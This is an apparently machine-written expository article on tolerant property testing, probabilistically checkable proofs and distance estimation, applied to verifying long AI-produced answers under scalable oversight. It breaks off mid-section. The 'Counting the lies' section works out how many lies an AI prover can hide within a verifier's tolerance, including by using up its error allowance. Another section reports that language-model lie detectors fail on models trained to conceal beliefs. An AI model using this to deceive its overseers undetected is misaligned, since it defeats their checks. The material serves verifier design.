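# Tolerant property testing and robust soundness when honest provers make mistakes

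## Spot checks and the assumption of a flawless honest prover

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how to judge a large object, such as a list of numbers, a graph or a written proof, after reading only a small random part of it. A tester must distinguish objects that meet some condition from objects that are far from meeting it. In tolerant property testing, the tester must also accept objects that contain a few errors. Some proof systems have a related feature called robust soundness, which means that when an object is invalid, the entries a random check reads are on average far from any pattern the check would accept. Both ideas matter when the party supplying the object tries to be truthful but makes mistakes.

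A prover makes a claim and backs it with a long answer made of many entries. A verifier, who is weaker or has less time, reads a few of those entries and then accepts or rejects. The prover may lie. For example, an AI system might answer 10,000 factual sub-questions on the way to some conclusion, while a person has time to look up only sixty of them. AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as the question of whether a bounded overseer with far fewer resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system. Some of the proposed tools come from complexity theory. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), for instance, adapts single-prover interactive proofs, which theorists had studied as a way to delegate computation.

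### Properties, distance and testers

In this literature, a property is the set of all valid objects. For example, "sorted" is the set of all lists in increasing order. The relative Hamming distance between two objects of the same length is the fraction of entries in which they differ. An object's distance from a property is its distance from the nearest valid object, which is the smallest fraction of entries that must change to make it valid.

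A standard tester works with a distance parameter e. It must accept valid objects (completeness) and reject, with probability at least 2/3, any object whose distance from the property exceeds e (soundness). A tester has perfect completeness if it accepts every valid object with probability 1. The 2/3 is a convention. Ron (2025) notes in *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* that repeating the test reduces the chance of failure to any γ, and the number of repetitions needed grows with log(1/γ).

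Checking that a list is sorted, for example, takes more than comparing random neighbours. Suppose a prover claims that a million distinct numbers are in order, but has swapped the two halves of the sorted list. Half the entries are out of place, but only one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, so a verifier that compares random neighbours will almost certainly miss it. Ron describes a better tester, due to Ergun and colleagues, in which the verifier picks a random position, reads the value there, and runs a binary search for that value. The search starts at the middle of the list, moves left or right according to whether the value is smaller or larger, and repeats. In a sorted list, it always ends at the position the verifier picked. In a list at distance more than e from sorted, the search fails for at least a fraction e of the starting positions. With e at 10%, twenty searches let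 such a list through at most 12% of the time and read roughly 400 of the million entries.

Binary search exposes so much because the order ties each entry to all the others, and because every search reads the middle entry. In Ron's example, the largest value in the sorted list is moved to the middle and the later values shift along by one. Changing one entry repairs the list, so its distance from sorted is one in a million. Yet every search for a value in the right half now meets the misplaced maximum, turns left and fails, so half of all starting positions fail. A verifier who runs twenty searches will accept this list about once in a million attempts, whether someone misplaced the value deliberately or by mistake.

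None of this violates the definition of a standard tester. The list is invalid but not far from valid, so neither completeness nor soundness applies. *Ramifications and related topics* (Goldreich, 2016) describes such inputs as "disregarded".

### Proofs and codes made for spot checks

Most evidence has much less internal structure than a sorted list. For example, a graph is 3-colourable if each vertex can be given one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The natural evidence that a graph is 3-colourable is a list of its vertices' colours. Suppose a graph is not 3-colourable, but its best colouring breaks the rule on only one edge out of a million. A verifier who spot-checks random edges will nearly always accept the false claim that the graph is 3-colourable.

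A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is the same evidence in a format that removes this hiding place. Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, state the central theorem for exactly this problem. There is a verifier and a constant γ above zero such that:

- if the graph is 3-colourable, some proof makes the verifier accept with probability 1;
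- if it is not, the verifier rejects every purported proof with probability at least γ.

The proof has polynomial length, and the verifier reads a constant number of its bits however large the graph is. The constant γ may be small, but a false claim passes all t independent runs with probability at most (1 − γ)ᵗ.

Redundancy makes such a format possible. Goldreich (2013) remarks in *Short Locally Testable Codes and Proofs* that without it there would be no chance of verifying a proof from a small portion. The redundancy comes from error-correcting codes, which turn a short message into a longer codeword so that any two codewords differ in many places. A code is locally testable if a tester can tell codewords from strings far from every codeword by reading only a few symbols.

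The simplest example is the Hadamard code, which encodes a message as a table with one entry for each subset of the message bits, recording whether the number of ones in that subset is odd or even. The table has eight entries for a three-bit message and more than a million for a twenty-bit message. To test the table f, the verifier picks two random positions x and y, reads the entries there and at x + y, and checks that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), with all sums taken modulo 2. If a prover misstates one message bit and writes a consistent table for the false message, half the entries differ from the true table, so anyone who can compute the correct value of one random entry has an even chance of detecting the change. If the prover alters only the entry for that single bit, the table becomes inconsistent, and in the eight-entry case 18 of the 64 possible pairs x, y fail the check.

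A Hadamard table is exponentially longer than its message, and much of the research since the early 1990s has tried to reduce this overhead. *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n) for Circuit-SAT via Code-to-PCP Holography* (2026) reduces it to a logarithmic factor and leaves linear length as an open problem. Its construction also has perfect completeness.

Perfect completeness is easy to assume in this setting because the "honest prover" of the theorems is an algorithm. Amireddy and colleagues give theirs in about a page of pseudocode. It computes the bits of the proof from a correct colouring and never miscalculates.

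### What a 1% error rate does

Suppose we replace that algorithm with an AI system or a person who tries to be truthful but gets 1% of the entries wrong, a fraction we call the honest error rate. The verifier reads sixty random entries, checks whether each is true, and rejects at the first false one. Sixty is a reasonable number, since a prover with 5% false entries would pass with probability 0.95⁶⁰, which is below 5%. But the honest prover passes with probability only 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so the verifier rejects it about 45% of the time.

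An error rate near 1% is a plausible assumption. According to AIgazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, now an older model, reported that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. This report is secondhand and only a rough guide. Small error rates add up over many entries, which explains both the gap between these two figures and the 55%.

The calculation assumes independence, which the verifier's random choice of positions provides. If exactly 1% of an answer's entries are false, the 55% figure holds however the mistakes cluster within it. Variation between answers does affect the result. A prover who writes nine flawless answers and then a tenth with 10% of its entries wrong has the same average error rate but passes about 90% of the time.

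Redundant formats make things worse for the honest prover. If a random 1% of the entries in a large Hadamard table are wrong, a check that reads three entries fails about 3% of the time, so the prover has only about a 17% chance of passing sixty checks. The usual way to sharpen soundness is to run more checks and require all of them to pass. This doesn't hurt an honest prover who makes no mistakes, but one with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of passing 300 single-entry checks.

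### Three reasons why a true claim can fail

Imperfect completeness has three different sources, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

Some testers occasionally reject a valid object because of an unlucky random sample. For example, when testing whether a string has a majority of ones, the tester may draw a sample with too few ones even though the string has enough. Goldreich finds testers that always accept valid objects "more appealing" but regards two-sided error as meaningful too. The verifier can easily make these errors rare by running the test several times with fresh randomness and taking the majority verdict.

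Some true claims have no perfect evidence. Suppose the claim is that some assignment satisfies at least 99% of a large set of equations. If even the best assignment violates 1% of them, a verifier who checks one random equation will reject an all-knowing prover 1% of the time. Some PCPs lack perfect completeness for this reason.

An honest prover may err by failing to write down flawless evidence that exists. Tolerant testing studies this problem, which arises with honest but fallible AI systems. Fresh randomness does not help, because the mistakes are in the answer itself, and reading more of it only finds more of them.

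The basic definitions give such a prover no protection. *Tolerant Locally Testable Codes* points out that the definition of a locally testable code places no requirement on the tester for strings very close to a codeword, and compares this with PCPs, where the acceptance requirement covers only perfectly correct proofs. This is a little odd for codes, since people use them to survive a few errors. Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004), in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*, supplied the missing requirement by giving testers two distance thresholds, one for acceptance and a higher one for rejection.

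A verifier that allows for a prover's mistakes must have some random error of its own, because no useful verifier can accept every nearly valid object with probability exactly 1. Suppose a tester always accepts objects with at most 1% of their entries wrong, and reads fewer than 1% of the entries. Whatever it reads in a bad object, it could also have read in a valid object with just those entries altered. It must accept the altered object with certainty, so it must also accept the bad one, however bad it is. The tester therefore accepts every object. Goldreich leaves this version of tolerance out of the definition as "quite useless".

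### Lies and mistakes

Here, a lie is a false entry that the prover chose on purpose, and an honest mistake is a false entry from a prover who was trying to get it right. Research on language models makes a similar distinction. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Under this definition, a model trained to call the sky green lies only if it still believes the sky isn't green. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also requires that the speaker intend the listener to accept the statement as true, and uses its definition to distinguish lies from hallucinations.

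The verifier in a spot check cannot see any of this. It can find that an entry is false or that two entries contradict each other, but it cannot tell from the page whether a false citation was invented or misremembered.

The verifier could instead try to look inside the prover. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on language models. Three used the model's internal activations or output probabilities, and their median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie. On models that the researchers had trained to conceal something, the same detectors fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The fourth detector, a second model that read the first one's written reasoning, still scored 0.82 on these models, though partly because the researchers had picked models whose hidden beliefs were visible in that reasoning. The researchers conclude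 that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

For now, the verifier has to work from the entries alone, and distance summarizes them crudely. It counts false entries regardless of why they are false or where they appear. An answer with a hundred honest mistakes scattered over 10,000 entries is as far from the truth as one with a hundred lies, all in entries that support the one conclusion that matters.

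## Tolerant tests and how many lies the gap lets through

A verifier cannot tell lies from mistakes by distance, but it can use distance to avoid rejecting honest provers over a few wrong entries. Parnas and colleagues define a tolerant tester by two thresholds, e1 and e2, with 0 ≤ e1 < e2 ≤ 1. The tester must accept any object within distance e1 of the property and reject any object at distance e2 or more, each with probability at least 2/3. Between the thresholds, it may accept or reject. Goldreich notes that setting e1 = 0 gives the standard tester. Some tolerant testers work only for certain pairs of thresholds, for instance when e1 is below half of e2. Dixit, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2016), in *Erasure-Resilient Property Testing*, call a tester fully tolerant if it works for every pair.

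Suppose an answer contains 10,000 claims, each responding to a separate question with one correct response. The verifier can check any claim, but each check takes work. The only valid answer has every claim right, so an answer's distance is the fraction of its claims that are false. An honest prover gets 1% wrong, or 100 claims. The verifier sets e1 at 2%, to allow for an honest prover doing worse than usual, and e2 at 5%. It must then usually accept answers with up to 200 false claims and usually reject answers with 500 or more.

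### Verdicts and estimates

Parnas and colleagues also defined distance approximation, in which the algorithm estimates the distance to the property instead of accepting or rejecting. In the additive version, the estimate must be within δ of the true distance with probability at least 2/3. Ron describes tolerant testing and distance approximation as essentially equivalent and sketches a proof in both directions.

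Suppose we have an estimator and want a tolerant tester. We run the estimator with δ set to half the gap between the thresholds and accept if the estimate is no higher than the midpoint. In the example, δ is 1.5 percentage points and the midpoint is 3.5%. Unless the estimator fails, an answer with at most 2% false claims gets an estimate of at most 3.5%, and an answer with more than 5% gets an estimate above 3.5%. (At exactly 5% the estimate could land on the midpoint, so δ should be a hair smaller.)

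Going from a tester to an estimator takes a search. An ordinary binary search would ask whether the distance is above or below one half, which a tolerant tester cannot settle, because it needs a gap. The search therefore works in thirds:

1. Run the tester with e1 = 1/3 and e2 = 2/3.
2. If it accepts, the distance is below 2/3, so keep the interval from 0 to 2/3. If it rejects, the distance is above 1/3, so keep the interval from 1/3 to 1.
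3. Divide the remaining interval into thirds, use the two dividing points as the new thresholds, and repeat until the interval is no longer than 2δ. Return its midpoint.

If the distance lies between the two thresholds, the tester may accept or reject, but the distance stays in the search interval either way. Each round shrinks the interval to 2/3 of its length. For δ = 1.5 points, nine rounds are enough, since (2/3)⁹ is about 0.026. If an honest answer has 1% false claims, a tester that makes no errors accepts in every round, so the final interval is 0 to 2.6% and the estimate is 1.3%.

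The tester does make errors, though. If it errs a third of the time, it gets all nine rounds right less than 3% of the time. Running it several times in each round and taking the majority answer fixes this. With k rounds, each round's failure probability only needs to fall to 1/(3k), and the number of repetitions this takes grows only with log k. Ron puts the total overhead at a factor of log(1/δ), ignoring smaller logarithmic terms. The late rounds take the most work because the gap is narrow by then (1.3 points in the ninth round).

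This search needs a fully tolerant tester. Suppose the tester only handles thresholds in a fixed ratio g, accepting objects within distance e/g and rejecting those at distance e or more. We can start at e = 1/2 and halve e until the tester first rejects. Since it accepted at 2e and rejected at e, the distance lies between e/g and 2e, so we know it up to a factor of 2g. *Approximating the Distance to Monotonicity of Boolean Functions* (2019) proves a theorem of this form for objects whose distance is at least some minimum α. Some minimum is necessary because an estimate correct up to a factor would otherwise have to distinguish distance zero from distances barely above it.

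### From a standard tester to an estimate

A standard tester doesn't work for either search because its lower threshold is always zero. In the dense graph model, however, it can be converted into a distance estimator. The object in this model is a graph, a query asks whether two vertices share an edge, and distance is the fraction of vertex pairs whose status must change. Fischer and Newman proved that if a property has a standard tester whose number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the graph, it also has a distance estimator of the same kind. Their bound on the estimator's query count was a tower of exponentials, which is far too large to be practical. Gishboliner, Kushnir and Shapira reduced the bound to a double exponential. Carenini and Seth (2026) showed in *Testing Implies Distance Estimation with Polynomial Loss* that a polynomial increase is enough.

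Their proof uses the tester's rejection probability as a penalty. Let G be the input graph, and give each graph J on the same vertices a score equal to its distance from G plus twice the probability that the tester rejects J. The lowest score is then almost exactly the distance of G from the property. It cannot be much higher, because the nearest valid graph is at precisely that distance from G and the tester hardly ever rejects it. It also cannot be much lower, because a nearly valid J cannot be much closer to G than the nearest valid graph is, and a J that is far from valid has a penalty of at least 4/3, while no distance exceeds 1.

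Nobody can search through all graphs J, so Carenini and Seth show that some nearly optimal J has a compact description, with a short label on each vertex. Choosing the best labels is a constraint satisfaction problem, and a random sample of vertices gives a good estimate of its optimum. The theorem covers every graph property in this model, but it does not extend to all kinds of objects. For some properties of strings, tolerant testing needs far more queries than standard testing.

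### The price in random checks

In the running example, the verifier needs none of this machinery. It looks up n random claims and accepts if at most 3.5% of them are false. The amount of work depends on how large n must be.

The tool for this is Chernoff's bound, which limits how far the result of many independent trials is likely to stray from its average. Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, states it in terms of relative entropy, a measure of how different two probabilities are:

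D(a‖p) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

Suppose a fraction p of the claims is false and n claims are checked. For any a above p, the chance that at least a fraction a of the checked claims is false is at most e^(−D(a‖p)n). The same bound applies to the chance that at most a fraction a is false when a is below p.

One of Mulzer's proofs, applied to the most important case, bounds the chance that an answer with 5% false claims falls below the cut-off. Any particular sequence of n results with at most 3.5% failures is at least e^(D(0.035‖0.05)n) times as likely when 3.5% of the claims are false as when 5% are. The probabilities of all such sequences add up to at most 1 at the 3.5% rate, so they add up to at most e^(−D(0.035‖0.05)n) at the 5% rate.

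D(0.035‖0.05) is about 0.00263 and ln 100 is about 4.605, so the verifier needs about 1,750 checks to limit the chance of accepting an answer with 5% false claims to 1%. D(0.035‖0.02) is about 0.0047, so about 980 checks are enough to limit the chance of rejecting an answer with 2% false claims to 1%. With 1,750 checks, the verifier accepts if at most 61 of the checked claims are false. It then wrongly rejects an answer with 2% false claims less than once in a thousand times, and almost never rejects the honest prover, whose answer has 1% false claims.

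A midpoint cut-off makes the two errors unequal because results vary more at a 5% rate than at a 2% rate. Moving the cut-off closer to 2%, to about 3.3%, balances the errors at 1% each and reduces the number of checks needed to about 1,310.

These calculations treat the checks as independent, which is true if the verifier may draw the same claim twice. A sensible verifier would check 1,750 different claims. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) restates Hoeffding's result that Chernoff bounds also apply when no claim is drawn twice, so the numbers still hold.

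A test with no tolerance would need far fewer checks. *Testing quantum Gaussianity with constant sample complexity* (2026), which concerns quantum states, gives the standard formula for a test that accepts only if every check passes. If each check fails with probability at least L on a far object, about ln(1/δ)/L checks reduce the error to δ. With L at 5% and δ at 1%, that makes 93 checks, so tolerance multiplies the verifier's checks by 14 to 19 here. However, an honest prover with a 1% error rate passes this intolerant test only 39% of the time.

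The number of queries needed rises quickly as the thresholds get closer together. The numbers below are for e1 fixed at 2%, a cut-off midway between the thresholds, and 1% error on each side.

| Upper threshold e2 | Cut-off | Random checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 1,750 |
| 4% | 3% | 3,240 |
| 3% | 2.5% | 10,130 |
| 2.5% | 2.25% | 34,700 |

For a small gap g around a midpoint m, the number of checks is roughly 8m(1 − m) ln(1/δ)/g², so halving the gap nearly quadruples the number. A gap of one point requires 10,130 checks, so if an answer has 10,000 claims, the verifier might as well read them all. But the number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the answer, so for an answer with a million claims, 10,130 checks would cover only about 1% of them.

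A verifier that removes one of the two errors entirely must read far more entries. A tester that never rejects a nearly valid object must read more than a fraction e1 of the entries. *A Note on Tolerant Testing with One-Sided Error* (Tell, 2016) proves that a tester that never accepts an object at distance e or more must read more than a fraction e of the entries, as long as some object lies at distance 2e. In the example these limits are 200 and 500 claims, both below 1,750, but with a million claims they rise to 20,000 and 50,000, while 1,750 stays the same. The limits also understate how much a verifier must read when claims are directly checkable. A verifier that must never reject an answer with 200 false claims has to find 201 before rejecting, and if 500 of the 10,000 claims are false, it needs about 4,000 lookups for an even chance of finding that many.

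### Counting the lies

None of these papers counts lies. The counts below are derived here from the two thresholds and the honest error rate, using only subtraction.

Suppose a dishonest prover makes 100 mistakes, as the honest one does, and then replaces some true claims with lies. With 100 lies, it has 200 false claims in total, which is the lower threshold, so the verifier must usually accept. At 400 lies, the total reaches 500, the threshold at which the verifier must usually reject. The definition doesn't guarantee either outcome for 101 to 399 lies.

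For the test with 1,750 checks, the chance of acceptance falls more gradually than this as lies increase. By the normal approximation, the test accepts a prover with 200 lies and 100 mistakes about nine times in ten. At 250 lies the odds are about even, and at 300 lies the prover passes roughly one time in seven. A prover that understands the test and is willing to risk rejection will therefore tell more than 100 lies.

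The prover may also be able to avoid its mistakes. An AI system that gets 1% of its claims wrong at normal effort might double-check everything when it has a reason to. It could then use the whole error allowance for lies, telling 200 and still usually being accepted, with rejection becoming likely only at 500. In general, with N claims and an honest error rate h, a prover that keeps its mistakes can tell up to (e1 − h)N lies and usually be accepted, and is likely to be rejected from (e2 − h)N on. For a prover that makes no mistakes, these limits rise to e1N and e2N. A cautious verifier should plan for the second prover, since it cannot tell from the answer which one it faces.

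The upper threshold limits the total number of lies, and the gap mainly determines how many checks are needed to enforce that limit. In the example, the gap is three points, or 300 claims, but a prover that makes no mistakes can tell up to 499 lies before the guarantee of likely rejection applies. Thresholds of 12% and 15% have the same gap but would raise that number to 1,499. They would also need more checks, about 5,070, because results vary more at higher rates.

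Lowering the upper threshold reduces the number of lies a prover can hide, but the honest error rate limits how low it can go. The lower threshold must be at least 1% to guarantee that the verifier accepts the honest prover, and the upper threshold must be higher still. If the verifier sets them at exactly 1% and 2%, it needs about 6,600 checks, two thirds of the whole answer, and a prover that makes no mistakes can still hide 199 lies. Even a verifier that reads the whole answer must let through about 100 lies if it judges only by the number of false claims and still accepts the honest prover.

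If the honest prover's error rate fell to 0.1%, the verifier could divide both thresholds by ten, to 0.2% and 0.5%. A prover that made no honest mistakes could then hide at most 49 lies. But the number of random checks would rise about tenfold, to some 18,200. This would be worth doing in a long enough answer, but in one with only 10,000 claims, the verifier would have to read nearly everything.

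An honest prover can also reduce its error rate without learning anything new, by leaving doubtful entries blank. Dixit and colleagues show that a distance estimator can often be used to test objects with some entries erased. The algorithm fills every blank with the same arbitrary value, estimates the distance of the result, and accepts if the estimate is no larger than the permitted fraction of blanks. Blanks are even easier to handle when the verifier can look up single claims, because it can see them and limit them separately. The limit has to be strict, since a dishonest prover can leave blank any entries that would expose it.

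### When a false answer has distance zero

So far distance has equalled the fraction of false claims, because the verifier could look up each claim and only one answer was valid. Most testers check a weaker property that many answers satisfy, such as whether the entries are consistent with one another. If the prover moves every date in a correct chronology of 10,000 events ten years forward, the order of events and the intervals between them stay correct. Under a consistency test, the chronology therefore has distance zero from validity even though every date in it is false.

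If the true answer is consistent, an answer's distance from the nearest consistent answer is only a lower bound on the fraction of its entries that are false, because the nearest consistent answer is at least as close as the true one. A verifier who learns that an answer is 5% away from consistent can conclude that at least 5% of its entries are false. If the distance is zero, the verifier learns nothing about how many are false.

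The Hadamard code is a clear example of this. Its three-entry test accepts every codeword with probability 1, and Raskhodnikova's lecture in *Sublinear Algorithms* shows that any two distinct codewords differ in half their entries. So a prover that correctly encodes a false message passes every consistency check, even though half the entries in its table are wrong.

The same fact makes such a lie easy to catch once the verifier can check some entries against their true values. Suppose a tolerant test has established that a table is within 5% of some codeword. If that codeword encodes the true message, at most 5% of the table is wrong. If it encodes any other message, at least 45% is wrong, because the two codewords differ in half their entries and the table differs from its codeword in at most 5%. To tell an honest table with 2% errors from a table with 45%, the verifier can compare 24 random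 entries with their true values and accept if at most three disagree. It will err less than 1% of the time in either case. Direct checks on separate claims needed well over a thousand lookups to tell 2% from 5%.

The hard part is knowing the true values. A random entry of a Hadamard table depends on about half the message bits, so the verifier must know about half the facts in the message to compute it. Sometimes the verifier already has the facts, for example when they are the input to a long computation and only the result is in doubt. A proof format can then restrict the valid tables to encodings of a correct computation on that input, so that no valid table is consistent with a false result. If the facts are about the outside world, such as whether 10,000 cited documents exist, no code can supply them, and someone has to look some of them up.

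## Which standard testers forgive mistakes and which do not

By definition, a standard tester doesn't have to accept an object with a few errors, but some do anyway. Whether a tester does depends largely on how evenly it spreads its queries.

### Testers with uniform queries

Suppose a tester makes q queries and accepts every valid object with probability 1. Suppose also that each query on its own is equally likely to land on any entry, though the queries may depend on one another. Let f be an object at distance e′ from the property, and let g be the nearest valid object. When the tester runs on g, each query has probability e′ of landing on an entry where f and g differ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one query does so is at most the sum of these probabilities, qe′. If none does, the tester would read the same values from f and also accept. It therefore rejects f with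 probability at most qe′, which is at most 1/3 when e′ ≤ 1/(3q).

Goldreich gives a version for testers that sometimes reject valid objects. Such a tester accepts f with probability at least 2/3 − qe′. At e′ = 1/(10q), this probability is still above 56%, and repeating the test raises it back to 2/3.

The linearity test, which checks three entries of a Hadamard table, meets the conditions. It reads positions x, y and x + y, each of which is uniform on its own, so a table at distance d from the code fails a single check with probability at most 3d.

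It also fails with probability at least d, as Raskhodnikova proves. Give each codeword a score equal to 1 minus twice the fraction of entries in which it differs from the table. The squares of all the scores add up to 1, and the check passes with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × (the sum of the cubes of the scores).

The sum of the cubes is at most the largest score times the sum of the squares, so it is at most the largest score. The nearest codeword has the largest score, 1 − 2d. The check therefore passes with probability at most 1 − d.

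The standard tester runs 2/e checks to reject tables at distance e, and accepts only if all of them pass. For e = 5%, it runs 40 checks and makes 120 reads, so the union bound guarantees acceptance only for tables at distance up to 1/360, or 0.28%.

A verifier that counts failures does much better. A table at distance 1% fails at most 3% of the checks, and a table at distance 5% fails at least 5% of them. With a cut-off at 4%, Chernoff's bound shows that about 4,100 checks are enough to keep the error probability at 1% on each side. The same method works for any pair of thresholds with e1 below a third of e2.

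The guarantee of 1/(3q) weakens as the number of queries, q, grows. Ron points out that a tester whose query count is proportional to 1/e tolerates a constant fraction of e, as the linearity test does. If a tester makes 1,000 queries on an object with a million entries, the guarantee covers only 333 errors, or 0.03%.

### One wrong value in a Reed–Solomon codeword

A Reed–Solomon code turns a message into a polynomial of degree at most k over a finite field, and the codeword lists the polynomial's values at n points. The usual test picks k + 2 of these points at random, finds the polynomial of degree at most k that fits the values at the first k + 1, and checks whether it also fits the value at the last.

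Suppose a prover writes a correct codeword except for one wrong value. The test accepts if its sample misses that value and always rejects if the sample includes it. In the second case, the other k + 1 of the k + 2 sampled values are correct. Two different polynomials of degree at most k can agree at no more than k points, so the only such polynomial that fits those k + 1 values is the true one, and it does not pass through the wrong value.

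The probability of rejection is the share of samples that include the wrong point. *Tolerant Locally Testable Codes* calculates this share as C(n − 1, k + 1)/C(n, k + 2), which simplifies to (k + 2)/n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For n = 256 and k = 126 it is 128/256, so a single wrong value, at distance 0.4%, makes the test reject half the time. With three wrong values, just over 1% of the total, the sample misses all of them about 12% of the time.

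The queries here are uniform, so the union bound applies, but with q = 128 it guarantees acceptance only up to an error rate of 1/384, less than one entry in 256. The bound can be exact, as it is in this example, where qe′ = 128/256.

A test that always accepts codewords cannot reject until it has read k + 2 points, because any k + 1 values lie on some polynomial of degree at most k. Some other codes have tests that measure how badly a check fails, and these tests can be far more tolerant.

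### When some entries matter more than others

Binary search does not meet the condition of uniform queries, because every search reads the middle entry. A single maximum misplaced there can therefore make half of all searches fail.

Counting failures doesn't help this time. Consider two lists of eight numbers:

- 1, 2, 3, 8, 4, 5, 6, 7
- 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7

The first list has a misplaced maximum, and the second has every pair of neighbours swapped. Four of the eight searches fail in each, but sorting the first list takes one change and sorting the second takes four. In longer lists of the same two kinds, half the searches still fail, while the distance from sorted is 1/n for the first kind and 1/2 for the second, so no cut-off on the failure rate can separate them.

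Storing extra copies of the entries that a tester reads often, and having it read a random copy each time, can make its queries uniform. *Tolerant Locally Testable Codes* uses this method for one kind of proof but gives a counterexample showing that it doesn't work in general. The counterexample starts with a code that has a good tester and appends a second copy of the last symbol. The tester for this longer code compares the last two symbols in half its runs and uses the old test in the rest. The method therefore fills about half of the new string with copies of those two symbols. If a prover changes all these copies to the same wrong value, the comparison still passes, so the tester accepts at least half the time even though about half the string is wrong.

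### The graph of violating pairs

For sorted lists, the repair starts from the violation graph, which has one vertex for each position in the list and an edge between any two positions whose values are in the wrong order. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge.

The list's distance from sorted equals the size of the smallest vertex cover divided by n. To sort the list by changing entries, we must change at least one end of every edge, so the changed positions form a vertex cover. Conversely, the entries outside any vertex cover are already in order, so we can sort the list by replacing each entry in the cover with the nearest value outside it. In the list with the misplaced 8, all the edges meet at one vertex, so one change is enough. In the list of swapped neighbours, the four edges share no vertices, so sorting it takes four changes.

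A small sample can estimate the size of a maximal matching, though it can't measure the smallest cover directly. A maximal matching is a set of edges that share no vertices and to which no further edge can be added. If the matching has m edges, every vertex cover contains at least m vertices, one for each edge. The 2m endpoints of these edges also form a vertex cover, because an edge that touched none of them could be added to the matching. The distance therefore lies between m/n and 2m/n.

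Parnas and colleagues use the median to find such a matching, as Ron explains. A value is high if it is above the median and low otherwise. The left half of the list contains exactly as many high values as the right half contains low ones, and each of those high values is in the wrong order with each of those low ones. We can therefore pair them all, and estimate the number of pairs by sampling positions. No edge between the halves now joins two unmatched positions, so we can repeat the step within each half on the positions still unmatched. In the list with the misplaced 8, the first step pairs the 8 with the 4, and nothing else remains to be matched.

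Following every branch of this recursion would take too long, so the algorithm samples random paths through an approximate version of it. The estimate lies between half the distance minus δ and the distance plus δ. The running time is about (log n)⁷/δ⁴. For a list of a million entries, (log n)⁷ alone exceeds a billion, so the bound is smaller than the list's length only for far longer lists.

Ailon, Chazelle and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating the Distance to a Monotone Function*, reduced the running time to roughly (log n)/d, where d is the distance, while keeping the estimate within a factor slightly above 2. They call a position big if it starts or ends some stretch of the list in which about half or more of the entries are out of order with the entry at that position. The fraction of positions that are big is between d and slightly more than 2d. The algorithm recognises a big position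 by sampling stretches of increasing length on either side of it.

A misplaced maximum does little harm here. The maximum and its right-hand neighbour are both big, because they form a stretch of length two with one violation. No later position is big, because the maximum is only one entry in a stretch of three or more. So only two positions are big, however long the list is, whereas half of all binary searches fail.

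With a factor of about 2, a verifier can separate the running example's thresholds of 2% and 5%, since 5 is more than twice 2, but it could not separate 2% from 3%.

### Better pivots for the search

Counting big positions cannot remove the factor of 2. In the list of swapped neighbours every position is big, so the count gives a distance of 100% when the true distance is 50%. Saks and Seshadhri (2013), in *Estimating the longest increasing sequence in polylogarithmic time*, removed this factor with an estimate that is within a factor 1 + τ of the distance for any τ above zero.

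They motivate the algorithm with a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover claims that at least a fraction b of the entries are in order with one another. In each round:

1. The verifier secretly picks a random position.
2. The prover names a pivot, and the verifier compares it with the chosen entry. If the two are in the wrong order, the round fails.
3. Otherwise the verifier keeps only the part of the list, and the range of values, on the chosen entry's side of the pivot. The prover names a new pivot there, and so on until only the chosen entry is left.

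An honest prover takes every pivot from a longest increasing subsequence. Every entry of that subsequence then passes, so the round succeeds with probability at least b. A dishonest prover cannot raise this probability above the true fraction of entries in a longest increasing subsequence. Any two entries that pass are separated at some pivot, and since both are in order with that pivot, they are in order with each other. The verifier runs many rounds and accepts if the fraction that succeed is at least b − δ/2.

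This is binary search with two changes. The prover can avoid choosing a misplaced maximum as a pivot, so one bad entry makes only its own search fail. The verifier counts failures instead of stopping at the first. The pivots must also lie well away from the ends of the remaining part, or the search could take too many steps.

The algorithm has no prover, so it looks for a pivot itself by sampling candidates and keeping one that is in the wrong order with few nearby entries. Sometimes no such pivot exists, and most of the difficulty is in handling that case. The running-time bound for estimating the distance within an additive δ is a power of log n multiplied by (1/δ) raised to a multiple of 1/δ. At δ = 1.5 percentage points, the second factor exceeds 10¹²⁰ even if that multiple is 1. The theorem establishes what is possible for very long lists, but it does not give a practical verifier at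 that precision.

Saks and Seshadhri show that a tester can't simply sample a few random entries and measure how far the sample is from sorted, because the sample can miss violations between nearby entries. If a sorted list of a million numbers is cut into blocks of ten and each block is reversed, at most one entry per block can stay, so 90% of the entries must change. But sixty random entries have less than a 2% chance of including two from the same block, and if they don't, the sample is perfectly sorted.

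The factor of 2 disappears for lists of zeros and ones. Every violation joins a one to a later zero, and in such a graph the largest matching and the smallest vertex cover have the same size. Raskhodnikova presents an algorithm that estimates a list's distance from sorted by computing the distance for a random sample. It takes time proportional to 1/δ², regardless of the list's length.

*Tolerant Testers for Subgraph-Freeness* (2026) adapts the violation graph to graphs that should contain no copy of some small pattern, such as a triangle. Its algorithm treats the copies as vertices of an auxiliary graph and estimates the size of a maximal set of copies in which no two share an edge. Each copy in such a set requires a separate edge deletion, just as each edge of a matching in the violation graph requires a separate change.

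### Counting components

Tolerant testing of connectivity in sparse graphs takes few queries. A graph is connected if there is a path between every two vertices. The verifier can ask for the neighbours of any vertex, and distance is the number of edges that must be added or removed, divided by M, an upper bound on the number of edges. Let D be M/n, where n is the number of vertices.

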